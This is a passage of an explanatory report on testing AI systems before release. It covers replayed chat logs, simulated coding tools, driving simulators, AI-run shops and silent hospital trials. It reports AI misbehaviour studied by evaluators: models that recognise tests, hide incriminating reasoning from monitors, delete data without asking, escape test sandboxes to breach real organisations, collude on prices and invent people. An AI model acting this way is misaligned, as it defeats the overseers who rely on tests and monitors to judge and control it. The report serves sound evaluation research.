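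$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r_{\text{live}}}=\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r_{\text{live}}}$$

The first fraction on the right measures the error from old openings, since only the conversations differ between its numerator and denominator. The other compares a replay with live use on the same population of conversations, so it measures the error from the replay environment. The forecast can be right by accident if these errors cancel, as when old openings halve the estimate and a faulty environment doubles it.

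The replay environment was the main source of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that most of the problem arose because they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. If so, future forecasts should be better, since OpenAI can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

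A developer can measure only part of this before release, because the new model has no live conversations yet. But the developer can run the old model on its own past conversations and compare the result with the known live rate, much as Schultzberg and Ottens recommend for search systems.

Old conversation openings still caused some error. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation. The researchers drew openings from the old model's whole period of use, and they now think the most recent weeks would have been better.

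### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read finished transcripts and labelled each one as a test or as ordinary use. Other graders searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model, and for statements that the model was being tested for alignment.

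| Measure | Live conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that it is being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Model shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, nearly the same share as for live ones. On all three measures, the replay results were within a factor of 2.6 of the live results.

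The traditional tests were easy to spot. They included competition mathematics and a well-known set of programming tasks. The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". According to OpenAI, many of its traditional tests use real user prompts and don't have this problem. The comparison therefore shows how recognisable artificial tests are, but provides less evidence about the Challenging Prompts.

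The detector's labels also show only what a model can infer from a finished transcript when asked. The model that wrote the replies may not have considered the question, though surprises can prompt it to do so even in live use. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the examples of tool errors and files that someone edited after the model last read them.

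### Simulated tools for coding agents

A chat reply is mostly text, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other services, and each step depends on the results of earlier calls. To replay such a task exactly, a developer would have to restore every file and service to its earlier state. If the developer connected the new model to live systems instead, the model could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

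OpenAI used about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5.5 attempted the final step of each task, while another language model, GPT-5.4, simulated what the tools would have returned. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw the real and simulated versions side by side and tried to pick the real one.

With no extra help, the simulated version fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing. Each addition helped on its own. The simulator probably invents much less when it has the copy of the code, because it can run many commands and report the true result.

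A score near 50% means this judge couldn't tell the difference, though a better one might. The researchers therefore also ran GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, and its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This supports the simulator's realism for a model whose behaviour they already knew. The old transcript is less useful when a new model takes a different route through a task.

OpenAI has since used the method on its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. But the judge mistook the simulated runs for real ones only 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original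 traffic, which came from several models.

Astra might therefore have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. To check this, OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it can't rule out suspicions that Astra didn't write down. The monitor also judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and the same document reports that Astra puts less incriminating information there than Sol did. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

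### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's chat logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting estimates missed the live rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

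These results are surprisingly good for such old conversations, but they don't extend to agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five OpenAI models and found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work. About two-thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

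Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for the dishonesty-related categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger loss for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a grader can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts if it can't see them.

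Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial test conversations, for the 11 models that appear in both. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may just be measuring general quality. They also note that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, although a different OpenAI judge gave nearly the same order.

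### Limits of the forecasts

Each replay stops after one reply, so it can't show a model and a user leading each other astray over 20 messages. Early experiments with longer replays didn't improve the estimates, possibly because the grader checked only the last reply. Checking one reply is a better way to catch an insult or an invented fact than a gradual change in behaviour. For agents that work for a long time, OpenAI recommends tests that match the length of real tasks.

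The main study also left out business accounts, temporary chats, software that calls the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A forecast from the remaining chats may not hold for a law firm that regularly uploads contracts.

An imperfect grader can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If the grader misses half of all lies in both the replays and live use, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. For dishonesty, the grader relies heavily on the chain of thought (CoT). The publication Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote the study, as "deeply worried by the trend of decreasing CoT monitorability", meaning that chains of thought are becoming less useful for catching misbehaviour.

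Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only once models can do more. Someone who has never had an assistant that can manage a bank account won't have asked one to move money. Replaying more conversations won't reveal dangers that arise only from such requests. Even for familiar requests, OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages.

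Nearly all this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the result. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeated the findings without checking them, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. In the study's favour, the researchers published the comparison in which their method did worse and corrected two mistakes that had made it look better than it was. Other teams can repeat the WildChat replays, but only OpenAI has the rates from live use needed to score them.

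## Testing in simulation and other controlled environments

In a controlled test, the evaluator creates the situation, so the test can include events that have never appeared in historical data such as chat logs or driving records. For example, an evaluator can simulate a child running in front of a car a thousand times, at slightly different speeds, without putting anyone at risk.

Control also makes comparisons fairer. Two versions of a driving system never meet exactly the same traffic on a road, so a difference in their results may come from the traffic. In a simulator, both can face the same traffic. Control also helps engineers explain failures. In his article for the University of York, Burton notes that after a failure on the road, engineers may be unable to determine what state the system was in. In a simulator, they can record that state and rerun the same seconds.

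A simulator may cover only part of a system. Burton describes simulating how radar signals pass through different materials, feeding artificial video to the software that recognises objects, and giving the software that plans the car's actions a simplified description of the road. Closed-track tests use a real car with real brakes, but dummies stand in for pedestrians. A benchmark usually doesn't react to a language model's answers. In staged consultations, such as those Google has used to test its diagnostic chatbot AMIE, actors playing patients can answer unplanned questions, but the advice they receive doesn't affect their health.

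### From scenarios to a rate

Like hand-picked prompts, hand-picked driving tests don't show how often a system will fail in use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) explains how to estimate the failure rate in use from test results.

1. The evaluator divides the operating conditions into scenarios that don't overlap, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". Details like the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance stay open.
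2. The evaluator estimates how often each scenario occurs in real driving.
3. The simulator runs many versions of each scenario with the details filled in, and the evaluator works out the share that end in failure.
4. The evaluator multiplies each share by the scenario's frequency and adds up the results.

In symbols:

$$\theta=\sum_i p_i\,\theta_i$$

Here *θᵢ* is the probability of failure in scenario *i*, and *pᵢ* is how often that scenario occurs. If *pᵢ* is measured in occurrences per million kilometres, the total is the expected number of failures per million kilometres.

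Suppose an evaluator has three scenarios and gets these results:

| Scenario | Estimated occurrences per million km | Simulated runs | Collisions in simulation | Expected collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | 5,000 | 100,000 | 4 | 0.2 |
| A cyclist crosses the path of the turning car | 1,000 | 100,000 | 30 | 0.3 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | 10 | 10,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
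| Total | | | | 1.0 |

If pedestrians really step out 100 times per million kilometres, the third scenario contributes 5.0 collisions instead of 0.5, and the total becomes 5.5 even though every simulated result is the same. More simulated runs can't correct this mistake, because it is in the estimate of how often the scenario occurs on real streets.

Such mistakes are easy to make with rare scenarios. If the estimate of ten came from 200,000 kilometres of driving in which the scenario happened twice, the true figure could by chance be anywhere from about one to 36 per million kilometres, and the total from about 0.6 to 2.3. The error could be larger if the test drivers avoided the streets around schools. Zhao and colleagues note that the frequencies also change over time, for instance when a city builds new roads or digs up old ones.

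The 5% collision rate in the third scenario needs checking too. Evaluators often use search software that picks the most difficult speeds and distances, which makes failures easier to find but raises the collision rate. Importance weighting can correct for this if evaluators know how likely each combination of speed and distance is in real driving and in the test.

Many teams leave out the frequencies and report *coverage*, the share of listed scenarios or combinations they have tried. Zhao and colleagues argue that full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. A team can test every scenario in the table without learning whether to expect one collision per million kilometres or five.

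### Checking the simulator

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulator reproduces reality. Engineers can check it by performing the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator, then comparing the braking distances and sensor readings. Close agreement is some evidence of fidelity, but a small error in a sensor model could have a large effect on how often the car crashes.

Zhao and colleagues therefore propose comparing the failure rates themselves. A simulator passes their test, which they call *Risk Estimation Fidelity*, if:

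$$\Pr\left(|\hat\theta_s-\hat\theta_r|\le\varepsilon\right)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The two estimates are the failure rates in simulation (*s*) and on real roads (*r*). The evaluator chooses the tolerance *ε* and the required confidence, 1 − *α*.

In the paper's invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 2.25%. The evaluator wants 95% confidence that the rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the calculation gives only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%. The simulator passes only after engineers improve it and the simulated rate rises to 2.9%.

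The evaluator then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83%, give or take about 0.15 percentage points. But the simulator may be off by up to two percentage points, so the range for real roads is about 0.7% to 5.0%, with 90% confidence. The original 500 road scenarios alone give a range of about 1.8% to 5.0%, with 95% confidence. In this example, the simulated runs add nothing to the road data's estimate of the overall rate. A smaller tolerance would make them more useful, but the evaluator would need more road data to show that the simulator met it.

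This problem is much worse for rare harms. Near misses that occur in 3% of scenarios are common enough to count in road tests. If a collision happened once in a million scenarios, 500 road tests would almost certainly include none, and a tolerance of two percentage points would be 20,000 times the true rate. Evaluators have the least data for checking a simulator on events that are too rare or dangerous to stage on a road, which are the events they most want to simulate.

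Rates can also match even when the failures differ. A simulated car might hit cyclists at dusk, for example, while the real one hits them in low sun. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using their check alongside others that compare individual cases. They also point out that missing a real hazard is worse than simulating crashes that would never happen on a road, since engineers can tolerate the extra crashes but a missed hazard could kill someone.

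Engineers who keep adjusting a simulator until it matches the same 500 road scenarios may overfit it to those scenarios, as traders overfit strategies to backtests. The final check therefore needs road data that the engineers didn't use for the adjustments.

### Relying mainly on simulation

Despite these limits, there is a good case for doing most testing in simulation. Showing through road driving alone that a car rarely crashes would take millions of kilometres, and Burton notes that the count starts again whenever the software changes. Most of those kilometres would also be uneventful.

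In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) show how much a well-designed simulation can find. They tested four open-source autopilots at moments when a car goes from approaching cautiously to committing itself, for example to crossing a junction. They used each car's braking and acceleration to calculate positions and speeds at which a safe choice was only just possible. Any crash counted against the autopilot because it could have been avoided. The tests exposed major defects in all four autopilots, including accidents, software failures and traffic violations. Random simulation would rarely have produced these situations, because they depend on exact combinations of speed and distance.

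Li and colleagues also argue that an autopilot that passes the hardest cases will pass the easier ones, which would greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Their argument depends on assumptions about how a well-designed autopilot behaves, and a system that learned to drive from examples may not meet them. Such a system could handle a narrow gap in traffic but misjudge a wider one.

Carefully chosen scenarios can reveal more faults than ordinary driving when the faults occur in rare situations, but fewer when they occur in common ones. Suppose the software has one fault, which causes a failure in 10% of runs of a single scenario. An evaluator who spreads 1,000 runs evenly over 100 scenarios runs that scenario ten times and has a 65% chance of finding the fault. If the scenario makes up only 0.1% of ordinary driving, testing 1,000 randomly chosen driving situations would reveal the fault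 less than 10% of the time. If it makes up 20%, random testing would almost certainly reveal the fault, while the even spread would still miss it 35% of the time. A fault in the more common scenario would also cause 200 times as many failures on the road.

Zhao and colleagues use a formal model and reach the same general conclusion, that neither method is always better. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal use. A team could fix many faults like these without making its system noticeably safer.

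The main objection to relying on simulation is that the list of scenarios leaves out any situation nobody imagined. In the formula for the failure rate, leaving out a scenario has the same effect as setting its frequency to zero, however dangerous it is. Even Li and colleagues assume that other vehicles obey traffic rules, and they start their tests from a description of the road that the car's software has already interpreted. Their tests can't show what happens when another driver runs a red light or a camera fails to detect a lorry.

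Burton suggests recreating unexpected road events in the simulator and then varying them. This adds scenarios to the test list, but only after each event has happened somewhere. Evaluators can also count the events in recordings of ordinary driving that match no scenario on the list. If they keep finding new ones, the estimated failure rate leaves out an unknown amount of risk. Simulation is therefore better for showing that a system is unsafe, or that one version is worse than another, than for showing that harm stays below a limit.

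### A simulated shop and a real one

Two experiments with AI shopkeepers show what a simulation can leave out. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a later experiment in which Andon Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025.

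| | Simulated shop | Office shop |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A formula that turned price, product range, weekday and weather into sales | Employees who could message the agent |
| Wholesalers | Another language model, which wrote replies using real product information | Andon Labs staff, though the agent didn't know this |
| Restocking | A second software agent | Andon Labs staff |
| Repetition | Five runs per model | One run |

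In the simulation, each model started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its results varied widely, and its worst run ended with $476. In its shortest run, it tried to restock the machine before a delivery had arrived and concluded that the business had failed. It announced the closure, then wrote to the FBI to report the daily fee as a crime.

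The office shop, run by the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money, and much of the trouble came from conversations with customers. The simulated customers bought less when prices were too high but couldn't ask for a discount, whereas Anthropic's employees talked the agent into discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When one employee pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were employees, the agent announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

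Similar things happened when Andon Labs put agents in charge of seven real machines at several companies. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), one agent offered $50 of store credit for $1, then agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1.

Other problems arose from laws and office politics that the simulation didn't include. A later account, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes how an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January. The shopkeeper agent and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive agent's name, the shopkeeper announced that an employee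 had been elected chief executive.

An even simpler example comes from a café that Andon Labs runs in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the café's AI manager ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. Someone building a simulated café might easily forget to specify whether the kitchen could cook eggs.

Comparing the two shops doesn't isolate what simulation misses, because the models and their tools were different and the customers were unusual. Andon Labs reports that people at the companies hosting its machines tried to trick the agents several times a day, and accepts that this makes the tests less realistic. A simulator could also include manipulative customers once someone had thought of them.

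The simulation gave some warning of the breakdowns. In *Vending-Bench*, a model had lost track of its situation and appealed to the authorities. The agent in the office behaved similarly, though the details were new. It invented a conversation with a nonexistent member of Andon Labs' staff, claimed that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer, and tried to email Anthropic's security team when people questioned this.

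People also stopped some mistakes in the real shops before they had their full effect. The onion contract was one, and in another case a human reviewer stopped an email in which an agent asked MIT about licensing its algorithms. Andon Labs says none of its agents made a meaningful profit even with regular help from its staff. The office shop's later profits were also made with human support, so they can't show how an unsupervised shop would have done.

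Simulations have since drawn on lessons from real shops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a new version with hostile suppliers and delays. Another version lets several models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in 2026 these models began to coordinate their prices without being told to. One model proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. A simulation can therefore reveal system behaviour that the simulation's designers didn't expect, even though they chose the surroundings.

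It is hard to tell from a simulation whether a model would treat real people the same way. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) says that Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed. Testing in real businesses avoids this problem but makes it hard to measure how often a failure happens. For example, when a radio station run by Google's Gemini played a song associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request, Andon Labs couldn't set up hundreds of identical stations to see how often this would recur.

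To address this, the company copied the station's accumulated history and continued from that point in simulation. It made the same request to four models, 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Even with no failures in 25 trials, a model's true failure rate could be as high as about 11%. Petersson says the models showed much less sign of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The method lets testers repeat a real, unforeseen event exactly, but what happens after the copied history is still only as realistic as the simulator.

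### Verifying that a test is isolated

The letter to the FBI did no harm because the simulated shop's email reached nobody. The agent in the office shop couldn't send real emails either, although its web search was real. A controlled test is safe only if every action that could cause harm stays inside it, and each connection to a real service could let such an action affect the outside world.

In 2026, AI agents escaped test environments at two leading developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack that its agents probably carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI identified them about a week after the attack began, after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic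 found its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

Evaluators therefore need to test the isolation before the system. They can try to reach outside addresses from within the test environment, check that it contains no working passwords for real services, and repeat both checks after every change to the set-up. A record of outgoing traffic, stored where the agents can't alter it, helps to catch routes that the checks missed. Someone also has to watch that record and be able to cut the connection, because if the isolation fails unnoticed, the system is operating in the real world unsupervised.

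## Silent trials on live data

Live data contain problems that nobody thought to include in a simulator. A hospital may start saving its scans in a different file format, or a nurse may enter a patient's blood pressure twenty minutes late. In a silent trial, evaluators can see whether a system handles these problems while it has no influence on anyone's care.

### Running the trial

Suppose a hospital wants to run the triage assistant silently for three months.

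1. Engineers connect the assistant to the live records, so that it rates each patient at the moment when it would do so in real use. It receives only what staff have entered by then.
2. They store each rating with the time and a copy of the inputs, in a place that the triage nurses and doctors can't open.
3. Before the first patient arrives, the evaluators write down the threshold for an urgent rating, the measures they will use and how large a loss of performance they will accept.
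4. They wait until they know what happened to each patient, then match the outcomes to the stored ratings.
5. They compare the results with those from historical records and look for the cause of every gap.

The third step stops the evaluators from trying several thresholds afterwards and reporting the best one. If the hospital uses the trial to choose the threshold, it needs data from new patients to test that threshold.

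A silent trial tests the data connections as well as the model. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for a six-month silent trial in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto. The model uses signals from the bedside monitors to estimate the risk that a child will deteriorate. These signals can arrive late, out of order or not at all, so the plan includes a log of every system failure. In a speed test, half of the data passed through the system within 4.6 seconds, but a tenth took more than a minute. A delay that long could matter for a child whose heart is about to stop, even if the prediction is right.

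McCradden and colleagues think that hospitals run too few silent trials and use them too narrowly. Their paper introduces CANAIRI, an international group that plans to write guidance on the method. The group wants trials to involve patients and to test, for example, whether a system treats different groups of local patients fairly.

### The kidney model that flagged every scan

Infants with hydronephrosis usually have an ultrasound every three to six months for several years. Some also have a test that involves a needle, a catheter and a radioactive tracer. The model in *The silent trial* was meant to spare some infants these tests by predicting from an ultrasound whether a kidney would recover on its own or need surgery.

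The researchers, at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, had 1,643 past kidney scans from 294 children and held back a random fifth for testing. They set the model's threshold to aim for a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it would flag 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery. On the held-back scans, it flagged 92% of those kidneys. Its *specificity*, the share of the other kidneys that it left unflagged, was 69%.

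From August to December 2020, a separate team ran the model on 523 new scans while clinicians treated their patients as usual. The model flagged every scan, so it caught 100% of the kidneys that needed surgery but had a specificity of 0%. Its AUROC was 0.50. Sensitivity had risen, so anyone who looked only at that measure would have thought the model had improved.

The team had three possible explanations. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. The images also looked different, even though the team had cropped and adjusted them in the same way as before.

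The researchers first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, which barely helped. The original scans were JPEGs, but the new ones were PNGs, a format that compresses images without discarding detail. When the team converted the new scans to JPEGs, the model regained most of its lost performance. It had probably come to depend on the slight distortions that JPEG compression causes.

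| Version of the model | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-back past scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| With age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| With age and side added, scans saved as JPEGs | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| The same, retrained with scans from the first trial | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

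The score of 0.85 wasn't a fair test of the repair, because the team had used the first trial's scans to find the fault, then tried several remedies on them and kept the one that worked. They also added those scans to the training data, so they needed a second trial, with 711 new scans, to learn whether the model would work on cases not used in the repair. It did, and a version without age and side scored 0.92, so these first two suspected causes mattered little.

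The recovery in AUROC makes the final model look better than it was. In the second trial, 636 of the 711 scans showed kidneys that didn't need surgery. With a specificity of 54%, the model wrongly flagged about 290 of them and correctly flagged about 73 others, so four in five flags were wrong. This was partly because the threshold was meant to give a sensitivity of 90% but gave 97%. A higher threshold would produce fewer false flags, but the hospital would have to check it on more patients.

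The team also checked the model on separate groups of patients and found a sensitivity above 90% in each, but some of the groups were tiny. In the second trial, the model flagged all six scans of girls' kidneys that needed surgery, but with so few scans, its true sensitivity for girls could be as low as about 61%.

### Smaller losses at two other hospitals

Deciding what to do about a small drop in performance is harder than noticing that a model has fallen to chance. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) ran 12 models silently at Stanford for five weeks. When a doctor orders a blood test, each model predicts whether one of the results, such as sodium or haemoglobin, will be abnormal. A hospital could use the predictions to discourage tests whose results are obvious in advance.

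All 12 models had a lower AUROC on live patients than on past records. The loss ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium and averaged about 0.05. The potassium model fell from an already low 0.67 to 0.60. The models shared a hospital, a method and a data connection, so one fault could have affected them all, and the results are not 12 independent confirmations that live performance is worse.

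Corbin and colleagues suggest three possible causes. Patients or medical practice may have changed since the training period, which ended in 2021. Some information that the research database showed as available at the time of the order may not have been available yet. The team also had to match each item in the live records to its equivalent in the research database, which is built from those records through several conversions, and some matches were imperfect. The models did better for patients with more information available, which fits the second and third causes, but the team didn't measure how much each cause contributed.

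A hospital could tell these causes apart by waiting until the live patients' records reach the research database, then running the model on those patients again. If its performance recovers, the problem is the live data connection or the timing of entries. If it stays low, the patients or clinical practice have probably changed. OpenAI used the same reasoning when it ran GPT-5.4 on openings from that model's own live conversations.

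A model at GOSH, a children's hospital in London, lost more accuracy on live data. It predicts whether a heart patient will stay for more than three days. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that it was right for 88% of past patients but only 77.6% of the 1,052 live admissions in the first half of 2024. The paper calls the live results consistent with the earlier ones, which seems generous because the error rate had nearly doubled. A change in the balance of long and short stays can't explain this, because the model became worse at recognising both. If the team had set a maximum acceptable loss of accuracy before the trial, readers would know whether the model had passed.

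The computing for a silent trial can be inexpensive. Stanford spent under $300 on cloud services for its trial, though the hospital also needed engineers, data scientists and specialists in its records system.

### False alarms when a condition becomes rarer

A model's alarms can become less reliable even if the model works as well as before. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (Shamout, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for emergency departments in New York that predicts whether a patient will die, need a breathing tube or enter intensive care within 96 hours. The team ran an early version, which used only chest X-rays, silently from 22 May to 24 June 2020.

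The AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.748 on past data, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a trial of 375 X-rays. The patients differed more, with deterioration following 20.3% of X-rays in the past data but only 10.1% (38 of 375) in the silent trial.

To see what this does to the alarms, let *p* be the share of patients who deteriorate:

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

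Assume a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, which is probably better than this model could manage. For every 1,000 patients, the numbers are:

| | Past data | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 203 | 101 |
| Correct alarms | 183 | 91 |
| Patients who don't deteriorate | 797 | 899 |
| False alarms | 159 | 180 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 53% | 34% |

Doctors used to about half of the alarms being false would now find that two in three were, and they might start to ignore them. The AUROC would not show this, because it doesn't depend on how many patients deteriorate.

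Sensitivity and specificity may change too, because the mix of cases can change. Deaths made up 43% of the bad outcomes in the past data but 18% in the silent trial, where 25 of the 38 bad outcomes were admissions to intensive care. A model that is good at recognising dying patients may be worse at recognising those who will need intensive care and survive.

With so few bad outcomes, the trial could detect only large changes of this kind. If the model had caught 34 of the 38 patients, a sensitivity of 89%, its true sensitivity could still have been from about 75% to 97%. When a condition becomes rarer, a hospital therefore has to run its trial for longer to get an equally precise estimate.

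### What silence hides

Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, conclude that a silent trial can test a system's accuracy on incoming cases, its speed and its reliability. Because nobody responds to the system's outputs, the trial can't show whether pathologists would work faster, decide differently or get better results for their patients. Finding that out requires a later test in which they see the outputs.

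Tonekaboni and colleagues plan to learn a little about how people respond to a model without affecting care. Medical trainees who aren't responsible for the patients at the time go to a child's bedside and record their own estimate of the risk. They then see the model's estimate and can correct it, giving their reasons. The researchers can measure the model's influence by comparing the trainees' assessments before and after they see its estimate, though a doctor who has to act on the estimate may respond differently.

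A silent trial also can't show how events will change once staff act on the system's outputs. If doctors used the Stanford models, they would stop ordering the tests with the most predictable results, and the hospital would lose the results it needs to check those predictions. A warning system has a similar problem. If doctors respond well to its alarms, fewer of the flagged patients deteriorate, so more of its alarms look false. Corbin and colleagues suggest randomising which outputs staff see after launch, so that evaluators can correct for these effects.

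Ordinary treatment distorts the results even during the silent trial. Suppose the intensive care model flags 100 children, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. If doctors notice 30 of those 60 on their own and treat them in time, only the other 30 deteriorate. The model's flags then appear to be 30% correct instead of 60%.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous if the model is meant to work without a doctor. If the model rates a child with early sepsis as low-risk, but a doctor spots the infection and cures it, the low rating counts as correct because the child recovered. More of these errors stay hidden in hospitals with better doctors.

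Some outcomes are themselves doctors' decisions. In the Toronto kidney study, a kidney counted as obstructed if surgeons operated on it, and the decision to operate can depend on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. Admission to intensive care is another such outcome, and it can depend on whether a bed is free. A model can score well on these outcomes by predicting what doctors will do, including their mistakes.

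One partial remedy is to track an earlier outcome that correlates with the one that matters, as *AI as an intervention* recommends for silent trials. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure over the next hour instead of survival, because treatment has less time to change it. Evaluators can also record what treatment each patient received and ask experts who haven't seen the model's outputs how much danger the patient was in. The experts may be wrong, but they can identify cases in which a patient did well because of treatment.

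### Consent and withheld warnings

Ethics committees allowed the New York team and the Toronto intensive care team to proceed without asking each patient for consent. They accepted that the risk was minimal and, in Toronto, that the unit also lacked the research staff to ask everyone. The argument is good as long as patients receive the same care as they would without the trial. The remaining risk is mostly to privacy, since the hospital is storing new predictions about people who don't know the predictions exist.

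The argument fails if the outputs can reach someone who makes decisions. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* objects to trials that are "silent" in the different sense that patients don't know anyone is using the AI, and argues that researchers must at least tell patients if the AI may affect clinical decisions. This rule applies to a trial in which doctors can look up the scores, though not to a properly silent one.

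Hospitals have reason to tell patients about a silent trial even when no committee requires it, and a notice in the waiting room would cost almost nothing. In the kidney study, 44 families answered a questionnaire about AI, and 68% supported its use in their care. Some of the others feared it would replace contact with their doctor, or felt they knew too little about it.

Deciding whether to withhold a warning is harder. Suppose the silent triage assistant rates a man as probably having a heart attack after the nurse has sent him to the waiting room, and a researcher notices. The argument for saying nothing is that nobody yet knows whether the assistant is reliable. If the kidney team had passed on its model's first warnings, the clinic would have received one for every scan, and healthy infants might have had unnecessary catheters and tracer injections. Passing on a warning would also change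 the outcome that the trial was meant to measure.

This case gets weaker as evidence accumulates that the system's warnings are accurate. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, a paper on AI for suicide prevention, suggests that a reliable and valid prediction may count as foreseeable risk, which calls for a response such as a safety check or a formal assessment. On that reasoning, a hospital has little duty to act on a warning on the first day of a trial, but may have a substantial duty by the third month if most of the earlier warnings have proved right.

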